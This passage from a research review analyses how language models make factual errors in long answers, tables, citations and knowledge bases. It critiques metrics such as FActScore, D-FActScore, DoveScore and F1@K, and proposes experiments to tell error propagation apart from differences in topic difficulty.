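Chakrabarti concludes that errors reinforce each other more in larger models. The ratio rises with every increase in model size, but the difference hardly changes after the second-smallest model, so the later increases in the ratio come from dividing by a smaller number.

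Ul Islam and colleagues found that right and wrong answers also came in runs in SLAQ's five-part answers. Accuracy was 45% after a right answer and 57% after four in a row, compared with 30% after a wrong answer and 24% after three in a row. They call this pattern momentum and take it as confirmation of snowballing, in which early errors cause later ones.

#### How mixed difficulty produces runs

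Runs like these can occur even when no answer affects the next. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on half of all topics and 30% accurate on the other half, and each answer is independent of the others.

Three quarters of its right answers are on easy topics, because easy topics produce 90 right answers for every 30 on hard topics. After a right answer, its expected accuracy on the next question about the same topic is therefore

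0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%

Only one eighth of its wrong answers are on easy topics, because easy topics produce 10 wrong answers for every 70 on hard ones. After a wrong answer, expected accuracy is

0.125 × 90% + 0.875 × 30% = 37.5%

The model is twice as likely to answer correctly after a correct answer as after a wrong one, but only because the previous answer indicates how hard the topic is.

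SLAQ mixes difficulty by design, since half of its topics are popular and half are obscure. A simple mixture, with 60% accuracy on half the topics and 20% on the rest, comes close to all four of its published figures:

| Preceding answers | Accuracy in SLAQ | Accuracy in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Previous one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Previous four right | 57% | 60% |
| Previous one right | 45% | 50% |
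| Previous three wrong | 24% | 24% |

SLAQ's runs therefore aren't evidence that its answers influence each other, though this doesn't prove that the answers are independent. Ul Islam and colleagues report no adjustment for difficulty. They also give one set of figures for models of very different sizes, which also mixes high and low accuracy.

Chakrabarti tries to solve the problem by excluding answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong. This removes the most extreme topics but still leaves easy and hard ones. If each answer in the original mixture of 90% and 30% topics contains eight independent claims, and only answers with both true and false claims are kept, a claim is false 39% of the time after a true one and 60% of the time after a false one. These figures match those for Qwen3 4B, even though errors in this example have no effect on each other.

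#### Correlation within one answer

Zhao and colleagues remove more of the difference in difficulty. They score each claim in a biography as 0 if it has support and 1 if it doesn't, then subtract the average for that biography. For claims *k* places apart, the correlation is

r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

where x_t is the score of claim *t* and x̄ is the biography's average. An obscure person raises the average for the whole biography, so a high error rate doesn't by itself produce a positive correlation.

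The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was close to zero for claims further apart. The team describes this as a weak, short-term effect.

However, this result is closer to the Qwen3 results than the two descriptions suggest. In a long series of right and wrong claims, the correlation between neighbouring claims is roughly the error rate after an error minus the error rate after a correct claim. The last column of the Qwen3 table therefore corresponds to correlations of 0.06 to 0.21. If 9% of claims are wrong overall, a correlation of 0.1 means an error rate of about 18% after an error and 8% after a correct claim. The same figures could be described as a weak correlation or as a risk of error that more than doubles when the previous claim is wrong rather than correct.

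Propagation probably accounts for only part of even this small correlation. A biography may have one section on a little-known period of someone's life, where errors would cluster. Splitting the text into claims can also turn one mistake into two neighbouring errors. If a model invents an award, for example, both the award and its date count as false.

### Whether larger models get worse faster

Chakrabarti titles the paper "Reliability Scales Inversely" and reports that larger models have a smaller error rate at the start of an answer but a much larger relative increase by the end. An increase from 10% to 20% counts as 100%, while one from 60% to 70% counts as only 17%, even though both add ten errors per hundred claims. Multiplying the starting error rate by the relative increase gives the approximate increase in percentage points:

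| Model | Starting error rate, LongFact++ | Relative increase, LongFact++ | Increase in points, LongFact++ | Increase in points, FActScore biographies | Increase in points, WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 8.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 18.6 | 5.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 22.9 | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20.5 | 26.8 | 37.3 |
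| Qwen3 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15.4 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17.0 | 31.7 | 40.4 |

On LongFact++, the largest of the three tests, the error rate rises by the most percentage points for the 4B model. The 32B model is still by far the most accurate at the end of its answers, where its error rate is about 28%, compared with 72% for the smallest model.

The other two tests fit the headline better, because the 32B model has the largest increase in both. (WildHallucinations asks about subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots.) But they cover only 64 and 48 subjects, and in both the 14B model has a smaller increase than the 8B model. The smallest model's results are also weak evidence, because 97% of its claims in the biographies were false from the start, so its error rate could hardly rise.

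Comparing odds, meaning errors divided by correct claims, partly corrects for this lack of room. On LongFact++, the odds of an error rise over the course of an answer by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest model, 2.7 for the 4B model and 3.1 for the 32B model. The decline in accuracy seems to get steeper between the smallest models and the 4B one. Beyond that, the evidence for a trend is weak.

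A steeper decline wouldn't show that errors cause more errors, because facts exhaustion predicts one too. A larger model starts with many facts it knows well, so its accuracy can drop further when they run out. Chakrabarti addresses this by dividing the WildHallucinations subjects into those with and without a Wikipedia page, and finds some decline in both groups. But a model can also run out of facts it knows well about a famous subject.

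### Changing how the model picks tokens

Chakrabarti also reduced later errors by 35% to 74% in an experiment that used a larger model from the same family as a reference, such as Qwen3 32B for Qwen3 8B. For each possible next token *x*, a program computes the disagreement δ(x), which is the smaller model's log probability for *x* minus the larger model's.

The program steps in when the reference model favours a token that the smaller model underrates by an unusually large amount. For the next few tokens, it replaces the smaller model's probabilities p_M with

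q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average of δ under the smaller model's own probabilities. The λ term makes tokens less likely if their δ is far above or below μ, and the ν term keeps μ unchanged. This reduces the variation in δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk.

In this invented example, the program halves the variance for a choice among three tokens:

| Token | Smaller model | Reference model | δ | Smaller model after the change |
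|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | −0.59 | 35% |
| B | 30% | 9% | 1.20 | 60% |
| C | 20% | 1% | 3.00 | 5% |

The program nearly eliminates C, which has a very low probability under the reference model. It also makes A less likely, although A has the highest probability under that model. So the method doesn't simply copy the reference model's answer.

Across six models from three families, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell substantially, from 34.6% to 12.8% for Qwen3 8B. The answers stayed about the same length and contained roughly as many claims, so the models weren't just saying less. In the four models that allowed a fair comparison, increasing the variance instead didn't reduce errors, which suggests the direction of the change matters.

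The size of the effect is uncertain because four of the six results come from only 20 to 23 answers each. Chakrabarti also reported the best of several settings for each model, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The paper describes the reductions as an upper limit and the method as not ready for ordinary use, since it needs the stronger model to run alongside the weaker one.

It is also unclear whether the method works by breaking a chain of errors. The program stepped in at 16 to 48 tokens per answer on average, so it could have prevented many errors directly, using the reference model's knowledge of which tokens were implausible. If a model has run out of reliable facts and is guessing, help from a better-informed model should reduce its errors even if its earlier mistakes don't cause later ones.

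A second version of the experiment changed only the tokens between one unsupported claim and the next, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims. But Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which both claims were unsupported, so any change to the second claim could only improve the result. For Qwen3 8B, 33% to 39% of the second claims became supported, whereas in the earlier table, 50% of that model's claims after an unsupported one were supported without any intervention. The selected topics may have been harder than average, but the experiment needs a comparison in which the model rewrites the same passage with its normal probabilities.

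### Experiments that could separate the causes

One useful check needs little or no new data. Ul Islam and colleagues could put their separate SLAQ answers in the same order as the grouped ones and look for runs. Each separate answer came from its own conversation, so any runs would have to come from differences in difficulty. Only runs in the long answers beyond that level could be due to propagation.

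Chakrabarti generated 25 answers to each LongFact++ prompt. A similar check would pair a claim from one answer with the claim in the next position of another answer to the same prompt. The two claims would share a topic, but the first couldn't have influenced the second. If unsupported claims still followed each other about as often as they do within a single answer, the topic would explain most of the pattern.

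A new experiment with tables could test both causes more directly. The model would fill in a table whose rows are already named, so that missing rows don't affect the result. The experimenters would prepare versions in which none, a few or many of the values before a chosen cell are wrong, and have the model fill in that cell many times in each version. The fact, its position and the length of the earlier text would stay the same, so a fall in accuracy would have to come from the errors.

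The wrong values should come from the model's own mistakes in other attempts, because an absurd number might have a different effect from a plausible one. One version should replace some correct values with equally correct alternatives, such as an area rounded differently, to measure the effect of editing alone.

Sadi and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with questions that the model answers correctly when asked alone, since an answer that was already wrong can't show a loss of accuracy. The repeat should include facts that the model gets right 70% or 80% of the time as well as the most reliable ones, because the less reliable ones may be easier to disturb.

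Experimenters should test linked errors, such as a wrong county name or unit, separately from unlinked ones. If only linked errors led to more errors, propagation could explain mistakes within a row or column but not a general decline in accuracy over a long table.

Changing the order of the rows would test whether knowledge runs out. A model could fill in the same well-known county's row after 20 other well-known counties or after 20 obscure ones. If accuracy on that row depends only on how well known the county is, it should be the same in both tables. If errors cause more errors, accuracy should be lower after the obscure counties, because those rows will contain more mistakes.

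The effects in biographies were only a few percentage points, so the tests would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, a study would need roughly 1,800 different cells in each version, or fewer if it compared the same cells across versions.

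## False or contradictory wholes made of claims that pass one by one

A checker can find support for every claim in a text that is still false as a whole. The text may combine the lives of two people into one, or put real events in an order that never happened. Records in the output can also contradict each other. At least one claim must then be false, but it can still pass if the check is loose or has nothing to compare it with.

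### Two people with the same name

Wikipedia has pages for two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. When Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley", it merged them into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such man existed, but the biography's FActScore is 100% because a Wikipedia page supports each date.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) uses 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, a search program fetched five short Wikipedia passages, and a model had to write a biography using only those passages. They contained the facts, and their titles often showed which person they were about, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the mistakes.

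Their score, D-FActScore, splits a text into the same claims as FActScore but then sorts them into groups. Two claims belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge could think they are about the same person. The checker finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and accepts only the claims which that page supports:

D-FActScore = (number of claims supported by the page chosen for their group) / (number of claims)

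One biography starts with John Hemming, the historian of the Incas, then gives him the school of a second Hemming and the physics degree of a third. Its FActScore is 100%, but its D-FActScore is 71%. A text can cover several people without losing points if it makes clear which claims are about whom. For example, one text clearly describes two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president and a congressman. Its claims form two groups, one for each man, and it scores 87% on both measures.

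Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see in each text | People whose facts it contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu, and D-FActScore reverses the order. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, but it presented claims about different people as if they described one person. Tulu copied less and was better at telling the people apart.

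The abstract's claim that D-FActScore was lower by over 10% for four open models is too strong. In the automatic test that covered all four, only Llama 2 13B had a gap that large, and only with one of the two sets of example answers in the prompt. The other gaps ranged from 2.3 to 8.6 points. Chiang and Lee also deliberately chose ambiguous names, and the models date from 2023, so the figures don't show how often current models merge people in ordinary use.

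FActScore's original automatic checker checks claims only against the page of the person in the prompt, so it would catch some of these mergers, but someone first has to decide which Dick Hanley the prompt refers to.

### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A false version has the same events but puts the outing with John first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

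The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts, each with four false versions. To make these, GPT-4o mini split each summary into a list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new text from the shuffled events. It received the events one at a time and was told that each happened after everything already written. When it received the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the shuffled order.

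The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours puts 10% of the pairs in the wrong order. The easiest lies have 80% to 90% of their pairs in the wrong order, and the hardest have 5% to 15%. Annotators read 200 of the lies and judged that nearly all changed the meaning of the original summary.

The tested methods score each text on how well it agrees with the source. Zheng and colleagues evaluate them with AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true text scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If two true texts score 0.9 and 0.7 and two false ones score 0.8 and 0.6, the true text scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

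| Method | Easiest lies | Medium | Hard | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, reading the whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

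The abstract's claim that existing methods scored below 65% is true of their averages but not of every level of difficulty. FActScore performed close to chance because the true and false texts contain the same events and so produce nearly the same claims. A better judge would not change that, but it might help the methods that read the whole text, since the strongest models tested are now well behind the best available.

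DoveScore is the team's own method. It separates events from descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts," and lowers the score for events in the wrong order:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and S_EO is the share of pairs of correct events that are in the right order. If a text has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but a quarter of the event pairs are in the wrong order, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 80%, while its FActScore would be 100%.

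DoveScore does much better than FActScore but only one point better than asking GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text. On the hardest lies, it does slightly worse than both whole-text judges in the table.

It is debatable whether these lies consist entirely of true claims. A text that presents Mike's violence as the next event after Amy's outing also claims that the outing came first, which is false. FActScore misses this claim because splitting the text discards the order of events. A method that also wrote out the claim "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John" could catch it. It would need to check only consecutive events, not every pair, because if each event came before the next one in the text, the whole order is right.

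Undated timelines and ranked lists are more at risk of this problem than most tables, where a date column puts the order in cells that a scorer can check.

#### False causes

Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other. Their score doesn't cover this kind of error.

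Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained a model to detect 11 kinds of hallucination. One category includes confusing people, periods or events, and reversing causes and effects. The detector put 83% of test samples in the right category, but its F1 score for this category was only 26.9. It often labelled such texts as free of hallucinations, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of background knowledge. The category also includes facts that lack key details, so the low score doesn't measure false relations alone.

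### Checking each cell with its row and column

Claim-by-claim scoring can catch many of these problems in tables if the scorer checks each cell as a combination of entity, attribute and value. "Texas" in Cook County's row becomes (Cook County, state, Texas), which is false even if other counties in the table are in Texas.

The same check catches the merged biography if it identifies the person precisely. (Dick Hanley, year of death, 1970) is true of one of the men, but (Dick Hanley the swimmer, year of death, 1970) is false. D-FActScore therefore mainly corrects for not specifying whom a claim is about. If every row has a unique key, checking cells this way should catch all misplaced values.

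Some faults show up only when cells are compared with the rest of the output or with the user's request. A row can repeat another row or describe something the user didn't ask for. A total can differ from the sum of the numbers above it, and a relation can appear in one table but not the other.

### An example with two linked tables

Suppose a user asks for all the projects that a research institute started in 2024, with their budgets, leaders and total cost. The user also wants a second table showing which projects each leader runs. The institute is invented, and a model returns these two tables:

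| Project | Budget | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| River survey | €200,000 | Ana Costa |
| Soil map | €300,000 | Ben Okafor |
| Survey of rivers | €200,000 | Ana Costa |
| Coast watch | €100,000 | Carla Weiss |
| Total for 2024 | €500,000 | |

| Leader | Projects |
|---|---|
| Ana Costa | River survey |
| Ben Okafor | |
| Carla Weiss | Coast watch |

The tables make 11 claims: four budgets, four project leaders, a total, and two entries in the second table. All 11 agree with the institute's records, so precision is 100%. But the tables have four faults:

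- "Survey of rivers" is another name for the River survey, so the same project appears twice.
- Coast watch started in 2022 and shouldn't be there. The table has no column for the starting year, so no cell contains a false date.
- The total is right for the two projects that belong in the table, but the four budgets shown add up to €800,000.
- The first table names Ben Okafor as the leader of the Soil map, but his row in the second table is empty.

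Anyone who used these tables could easily draw false conclusions. Counting the rows would give four new projects instead of two, and searching the second table for leaders without a project would wrongly return Ben Okafor.

Comparing the output with a reference table catches some of these errors. The first table should contain two projects, and the model returned both with every cell correct, so row accuracy is 100%. Row F1 is 67% because two of the four rows returned shouldn't be there. Neither score measures whether the total matches the rows above it or whether the two tables agree.

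A claim-by-claim scorer could add some of the missing checks. For each row, it could check the claim "This project started in 2024," which would catch the Coast watch row. Finding duplicates takes more work because a thorough check compares every pair of rows. A table of 27 rows, the average in RelationalFactQA, has 351 pairs.

The total and the missing link are easier to find because a program can add up the budgets and look for each project leader in the second table without knowing the right answers. But agreement doesn't prove that the tables are correct. If the model had written €800,000 as the total, it would match the rows, but the figure for 2024 would be wrong.

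If the second table had instead named Dan Ito as leader of the Soil map, the two tables would contradict each other. A strict check of each claim would find the false one, but a check that allows some error might not. With RelationalFactQA's 10% tolerance, one table could give Maricopa County's area as 8,400 square miles and another as 10,100, and both figures would pass.

### Bibliographic references

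A reference to a scientific paper has fields such as title, authors, journal, year and an identifying number, and each can be real even though no paper has all of them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web.

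The 26 models gave 24,518 replies. In 55.4% of them, the title matched no paper in four large indexes. Another 30.9% gave the title of a real paper with at least one identifying number that led to it. For these 7,581 references, the team compared the other fields with the paper's actual record:

| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Journal | 97.1% |
| Year | 95.8% |
| Author list | 51.7% |
| All fields | 48.3% |

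The models typically gave the right first author and invented the others, so someone who checked only the title, journal and year would approve many references with false authors. If errors in the three fields were independent, all three would be right 48.1% of the time (0.971 × 0.958 × 0.517), almost exactly the observed share. The share of fully correct references is low almost entirely because of the author lists.

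Models that are equally good at naming real papers can differ greatly in how well they describe them. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. In those replies, Opus 4.6 got the authors right 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 28.7%. The two models would score almost the same if only the cited paper's existence were checked.

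In a further 12.0% of replies, the title was real but no identifier led to the paper. Some of these replies combined parts of two papers. For example, one model paired the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Topaz and colleagues don't report how many replies combined papers in this way, or how often the invented co-authors were real researchers.

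#### References with web search

Web search reduces citation errors but doesn't eliminate them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for full entries in BibTeX, a common format for references. The models got 83.6% of fields right and 50.9% of entries entirely right. With about 8.3 scored fields per entry, only 23% of entries would have been entirely right if errors were independent, so the errors tended to occur together in the same entries.

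Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that wrong authors, years and venues tend to occur together because the model has found the wrong paper. But by their own count, only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries had three or more fields from another source, while 895 had just one or two errors of any kind. Most errors were missing values.

Their scoring is also lenient in two ways. The main score for authors checks only the first author's surname, which the prompt usually supplied. Requiring all the surnames lowered author accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%. They also accept a field if it matches any version of the paper, so an entry could take its year from a preprint and its journal from the published article and pass on both fields, even if no version had that combination. Of the 997 papers they first sampled, 134 had more than one version.

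In the best remedy tested, a program fetches the publisher's record and the model uses it to revise its entry. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%.

#### References that fit a condition

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to write short academic paragraphs with references, without search. In one version, the references had to come from a given range of years. At most 2.6% of references were outside the range, but the share that a program could match to a real paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

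GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake in RelationalFactQA when it listed Americans and gave them all the birth year in the question. Both outputs would pass a check that every year meets the condition. But the condition may not be the only cause of the fall. All the ranges ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, so they also steered the models towards recent papers, which they were probably less accurate about.

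Some false references reach print. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026) examined papers from the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a leading computing education conference. They confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers, and 2.3% of the 2026 papers contained at least one. They counted only references with provably false details, such as invented titles or impossible page ranges, so there may be more.

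### A knowledge base written by one model

The largest body of evidence on linked records comes from GPTKB v1.5, a collection of 100 million facts that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. The project first asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then asked about the people and things in its answers, and continued outwards for ten rounds. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports that the work took 18 days and cost $14,136. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, the same form as a table cell checked with its row and column. In a sample of 1,000 triples, 75.5% were true and another 5.0% were plausible.

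Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined whether the triples in a knowledge base elicited from an LLM were consistent with each other. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse must also hold, but the knowledge base stated both directions for only 16% of spouse triples. For siblings the share was 23%, the highest among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations. All the one-way triples could be true, so a precision score would not reveal that their reverses were missing.

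The team then asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 marriages. It gave the expected spouse in 9% of cases and no answer in 13%, and Ghosh and colleagues count the other 78% as hallucinations. If the 9% rate holds for all the missing halves, asking for them would raise the share of complete marriages from 16% to only about 24%.

The test asked the model to recall a marriage starting from the other spouse, which is harder than knowing that marriage works both ways, so it doesn't show that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry", as the paper concludes. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) reports a similar limit in models trained on facts from Wikidata, a public database. The models barely improved at answering the reverse questions as they memorised more facts in one direction.

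Duplicates and mix-ups were also common. The knowledge base labels about 124,000 entities (2% of the total) as other names for entities it already contains, and it may contain unlabeled duplicates too. More than 4,000 family relations connect a real person with a fictional character. For example, the wife of Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* later appears as the historical Eliza Hamilton. The relation "children" sometimes leads to a name and sometimes a number.

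Some of these faults come from the software that assembled the facts. For instance, it merged "founder" with "founder of", which made companies appear to have founded people. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a newer version that uses context to separate people with the same name and to merge different names for the same thing. Its 1.6 million entities make about 1.3 trillion pairs, too many to check for duplicates. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) therefore relies on samples and looks for duplicates among entities with similar names. Its estimate can miss duplicates whose names look very different.

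This evidence applies only loosely to two tables in one reply. GPTKB queried the model about each entity separately, so the model described one spouse without access to what it had written about the other. A model that has just written the project table can copy Ben Okafor's project into the second table. Missing links should therefore be less common within one reply, but the audit didn't test this. The audit also counted missing reverse relations, not direct contradictions such as two different birth dates for the same person.

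### Contradictions in long stories

Stories provide better evidence of contradictions within one output. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories that can run to tens of thousands of words and found that the models contradicted facts they had established earlier. Most of the errors were about factual details or time.

Facts exhaustion can't explain why a character's eye colour changes, because the model invented the colour and so didn't lack knowledge of it. Such errors fit the assembly explanation better, since the model has failed to keep track of something it wrote. But a story of that length puts far more text between two mentions of a fact than most tables do, and a table keeps each record's values together.

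Li and colleagues also found that errors tended to appear around the middle of a story. If each error simply made later ones more likely, errors should be most common at the end. Errors were also more common where the model's probabilities were spread over more possible next tokens, which suggests greater uncertainty about what to write.

Their checker uses a language model to pick out passages that might conflict, compare them in pairs and quote the evidence for each contradiction. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same checker on a new story-writing system, gives the score as

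error density = (number of contradictions) / (number of words / 10,000)

Six contradictions in an 8,000-word story give a density of 7.5 per 10,000 words. *ConWriter* recommends reading the density alongside the story's length, because a model that writes much less than requested has fewer chances to contradict itself.

Dividing the number of contradictions by the number of words doesn't fully correct for length. Contradictions arise between pairs of details, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of words. A story with 100 details has 4,950 pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would roughly double the contradictions per word, even if the model was no worse at retaining earlier details.

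Counting contradictions in tables would have the same problem, but there a program could compare only cells that describe the same attribute of the same entity. None of these studies has done this for linked tables in a single reply, so it is unknown how often current models would produce tables like the institute's.

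## Missing records and the effect of a required format

A missing record is harder to detect than a contradiction between two tables because the output contains no entry to check. Researchers disagree about whether to count a missing record as an error.

### Whether an omission can be false

One view is that omissions shouldn't count as hallucinations. A model that leaves Harris County out of a table of counties has said nothing false about it, and the usual definitions of hallucination, including the one Kalai and colleagues use, don't cover omissions. Penalising omissions may even do harm, because if a model loses points for a blank, it scores better by guessing, and a wrong figure that looks like a fact is worse for the reader than a blank.

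The opposing view is that a list implies it is complete. Someone who asks for the four most populous counties will assume that no other county belongs in the answer. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes a similar problem in prose, where a model presents one side of conflicting evidence without mentioning the conflict.

Which view fits better depends on the request. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into GAMUT, a Meta benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs. A "strict list", such as the core ingredients of a dish, must include every item, while a "flexible list", such as dishes that use a certain ingredient, needs only enough of them. The county request is strict. If the user had asked for a few large counties, leaving out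 Harris would not be a fault.

It also matters whether the reader can see the gap:

| Kind of gap | Example | What the reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit null | Harris has a row, with "unknown" under area | The area is missing and needs looking up |
| Unmarked gap | Harris has no row, but the smaller Maricopa does | Nothing, without knowing the answer already |
| Truncated list | A list of every US county stops after 51 rows | Something is wrong, if the reader knows roughly how many counties there are |

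Writing an explicit null is the most honest of these options, but a null can also be false. In a closed-book task, it usually means that the model doesn't know the value. Instructions for extraction tasks often require null for anything the document doesn't contain. A null then means that the value is absent from the document, which is false if the document gives it.

### Counting facts up to a target

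LongFact was an early attempt to measure recall as well as the kind of precision that FActScore measures. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports that it has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, each calling for a long reply. The program SAFE splits each reply into claims and checks them with Google Search.

Recall normally requires a list of everything the reply should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such a list infeasible for open-ended requests. LongFact's score, F1@K, replaces it with a number, K, which stands for how many correct facts a user would want. If a reply states N facts and S of them have support, then

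precision = S / N

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose K is 64. A reply with 20 facts, all correct, has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 31%, so it scores 0.48. A reply with 60 facts, 54 of them correct, has a precision of 90% and a recall of 84%, and scores 0.87. The longer reply does much better despite its six errors.

This score does encourage guessing. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

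F1@K = 2S / (N + K)

and one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. A model whose reply stands at 0.87 gains by adding any claim that is at least 44% likely to be true. At 0.48, the threshold is only 24%. The same is true of cell F1 in a table if blank cells don't count as answers, with K as the number of cells in the reference table.

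GAMUT shows that a score can penalise gaps without rewarding weak guesses. It turns each question into a list of checks, and a language model judges whether the reply meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each one. Within each level of importance, the score is

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missed + 2 × contradicted)

A reply that meets six of ten checks and misses four scores 0.6. If the model attempts one of the missing facts, the score rises to 0.7 if it is right and falls to 0.36 if it is wrong, so the attempt raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 70%. Under F1@K, a reply that also scores 0.6 would gain on average from adding any claim with more than a 30% chance of being right. The worry about discouraging caution therefore applies to particular scoring rules, not to counting omissions in general.

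The best model on GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Part of the shortfall comes from failing to recognise the object in the photograph, since scores rise when the question names it.

F1@K also counts facts without measuring which ones are missing. A reply to the county request could give 64 true facts about Los Angeles County, never mention another county, and have perfect recall at K = 64.

The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses the same formula and sets K, for each kind of prompt, to the median number of facts in the tested models' replies. Adding models that state more facts to the test can therefore lower another model's recall. Jafari and colleagues object that models' behaviour can't establish how many facts a good answer needs.

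Using a single K for all questions makes recall too low for short answers and too high for long ones. With K = 64, a reply that fully answers a simple question with ten facts has a recall of 16%, while one that gives 64 of the 200 facts relevant to a complex question has a recall of 100%. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also makes this criticism, but describes the errors as going in the opposite direction.

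If the request supplies all the facts the reply should include, K can be the number of those facts, as in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). A similar approach works for a table once someone has established how many records it should have. But even the right K shows only how many facts are missing, and identifying Harris as one of them requires a reference list.

### Reference lists of facts

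Liu and colleagues built such lists for FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 prompts. They took 649 from real conversations with chatbots and 447 from Reddit forums where moderators expect evidence. They left out questions with too many acceptable answers, such as "What are the ten best restaurants in Tokyo?", because nobody could list every relevant fact.

For the chatbot prompts, four language models wrote replies, and the reference list consists of all the facts in them that passed a check against Google results. For the Reddit questions, the facts come from popular human answers. These are the results for four of the twelve models tested:

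| Model | Chatbot prompts: precision | Chatbot prompts: recall | Reddit questions: precision | Reddit questions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2 | 67.3 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 12.7 |

On the chatbot prompts, GPT-4o, Mistral and Qwen have almost the same precision but differ by up to 14 points in recall, a difference that a score like FActScore would not detect. However, GPT-4o has an unfair advantage because it wrote some of the replies used to build the reference lists.

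Each Reddit list combines the answers of nearly three people on average, including whatever examples and digressions they chose to add, so the figures don't mean that the models left out five sixths of what a reader needed. It would help to know how much of the list another expert's answer would cover.

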